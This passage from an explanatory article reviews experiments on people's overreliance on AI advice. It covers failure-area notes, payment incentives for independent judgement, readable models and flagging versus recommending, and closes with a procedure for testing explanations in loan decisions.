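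The contrasts did not reduce overreliance. Neither did having people choose first, although it had in the meal experiment. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that an explanation of why someone's own answer is worse may be persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of deciding first. Such explanations also made participants feel less competent and less free to choose. In this experiment, whenever the AI was wrong, the alternative in the explanation was wrong too, so contrasts may work better when the alternative is sometimes right.

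### Telling people where the model fails

An explanation of one output usually leaves out how often the model is wrong about similar cases. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested one-sentence notes that give this information, such as that the model confuses two kinds of bird 80% of the time. The 225 participants looked for fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and others saw its answers along with notes on the ten of thirty cases that fell in its weak areas.

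People with the notes were about 14 percentage points more accurate on reviews, and about 8 points more accurate on birds, than people working alone. The difference on satellite images was not significant, probably because people were already about 90% accurate without help. But the notes were not significantly better overall than the AI's answers alone in any of the three tasks, so the evidence that they add something is weaker than it first appears.

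The notes clearly helped with one pair of woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers often accepted its mistakes, while those who also saw the notes were about as accurate as people working alone. On hotel reviews, the notes did not help people correct the AI's errors. For some reviews, participants read that the AI was right only 20% of the time. Since each review was either genuine or fake, they could have been right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite answer, but they did not do this. Cabrera and colleagues think the notes did not make it clear enough what to do.

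The notes did not change how much people trusted the AI or how helpful they found it. The researchers could not measure how much time the notes added, because participants took breaks. Someone must also find the model's weak areas first, and staff may start to ignore warnings that appear too often.

### Paying people to use their own judgement

As in the maze experiments, people may accept advice unchecked because checking it takes effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that a person who wants to maximise their own payoff will accept the AI's answer when

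$$P_{\text{AI}} \ge P_{\text{person}} - \frac{\text{effort}}{\text{reward} + \text{penalty}}$$

Each *P* is the chance of being right. Suppose a right answer earns 5 pence, a wrong one costs 5 pence, and working out the answer feels like losing a penny. The fraction is then 0.1, so someone who would be right 80% of the time on their own does just as well by accepting an AI that is right 70% of the time. Better explanations won't change this unless they also reduce the effort.

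In the experiment, 180 people had five minutes to classify 30 distorted images. All three payment schemes had the same maximum.

| Payment | Accuracy | Accuracy where people beat the AI | Images finished | Accepted the AI's answer without trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same reward for any right answer | 64.3% | 49.9% | 25.4 | 50.5% |
| Bonus for solving any image alone | 63.2% | 48.2% | 26.9 | 13.0% |
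| Bonus only when the AI was unsure | 65.3% | 57.3% | 23.6 | 19.9% |

Both bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI's answer outright. With the bonus for any image, some participants admitted choosing to "solve" an image when they already agreed with the AI, to collect the money. The targeted bonus improved accuracy on the images where people tend to beat the AI. However, it also increased mental effort, and people finished fewer images. Multiplying accuracy by images finished gives about 15.4 right answers per person with the targeted bonus, compared with 16.3 under the ordinary scheme.

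Holstein and colleagues report that the changes in accuracy were statistically significant, but this is doubtful. The targeted bonus raised overall accuracy by only 0.09 standard deviations. An ordinary comparison would need about 6,000 people per group to get their test result from an effect that small, and each group had 60. With groups this small, even the gain of 0.25 standard deviations on images where people beat the AI could be due to chance. The fall in reliance on the AI is far too large to be due to chance.

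### Models people can read

Rudin proposes avoiding method bias by using models that people can read, because these need no separate approximation to explain them. She warns that explaining opaque models instead is likely to perpetuate bad practices.

Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, prefer readable models where feasible, but note that nobody knows how to build a readable language model. A readable model can also discriminate through a proxy that its readers may not recognise, such as attendance at a women's college.

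Being able to read a model doesn't necessarily help people notice its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Everyone saw the same prediction, but only some participants also saw the weights.

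People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict. They did not follow its predictions more closely, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. The last two flats in the first experiment had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who saw the weights corrected these errors less than people who did not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with lower prices.

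The researchers suspected that the weights distracted people from the flats, and two further experiments support this. When participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, those who saw the weights corrected its errors better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that a flat was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

These results do not refute Rudin's argument. The experiments compared showing a model's weights with showing no explanation, so they give no reason to prefer a SHAP chart, which could distract people just as much. Also, the participants were laypeople pricing one flat at a time, whereas an auditor reads a model to find a bad rule. But for people who handle individual cases, a warning that a case is unusual may be more useful than seeing the whole formula.

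### When no explanation is better

An explanation that doesn't improve decisions still takes time to read and may make people too confident. *Explanations are a Means to an End* cites an analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions. About half of the studies gave people explanations, which did not significantly improve their decisions. In one of the paper's own re-analyses, people judged whether beer reviews were positive. Showing them reasons for both possible answers lowered their accuracy by about two percentage points.

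Sometimes even a model's recommendations do not improve decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found that recommendations from a risk-assessment system did not significantly improve a judge's decisions about cash bail, and its estimates of the effect were fairly precise.

An organisation can also have a model flag information about a case without recommending what to do. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. Recommendations from a biased model led both groups to choose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the same kind of model only flagged information, their decisions stayed unbiased. This protected their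 decisions from the model's bias without requiring them to detect it, though it would also weaken the influence of good advice.

A lender that leaves explanations off its loan officers' screens must still give rejected applicants accurate reasons.

### Choosing an explanation for one decision

A team that wants to add explanations to, for example, a loan officer's screen could proceed as follows.

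1. Write down who makes the decision, what they can choose, and how bad each kind of error is. Check whether a readable model would be accurate enough.
2. Test the model directly. Compare outcomes between groups, and try cases in which a suspicious feature points to the wrong answer. Repair any fault before explaining the model.
3. Plant a flaw in a copy of the model and see whether the explanation method finds it. Run the method on a sound copy too, to count false alarms.
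4. Have loan officers decide past cases with the prediction alone, and find out what they miss. Choose an explanation that supplies it in a form they can check, even if that is only a sentence about where the model fails.
5. Randomly assign officers to work with or without the explanation. Record their accuracy separately for cases where the model is right and where it is wrong, as well as the time they take. If they follow wrong advice too often, try having them decide first on the cases where the model is least reliable.
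6. Keep the explanation only if the improvement is worth the time, and repeat the tests when the model changes.
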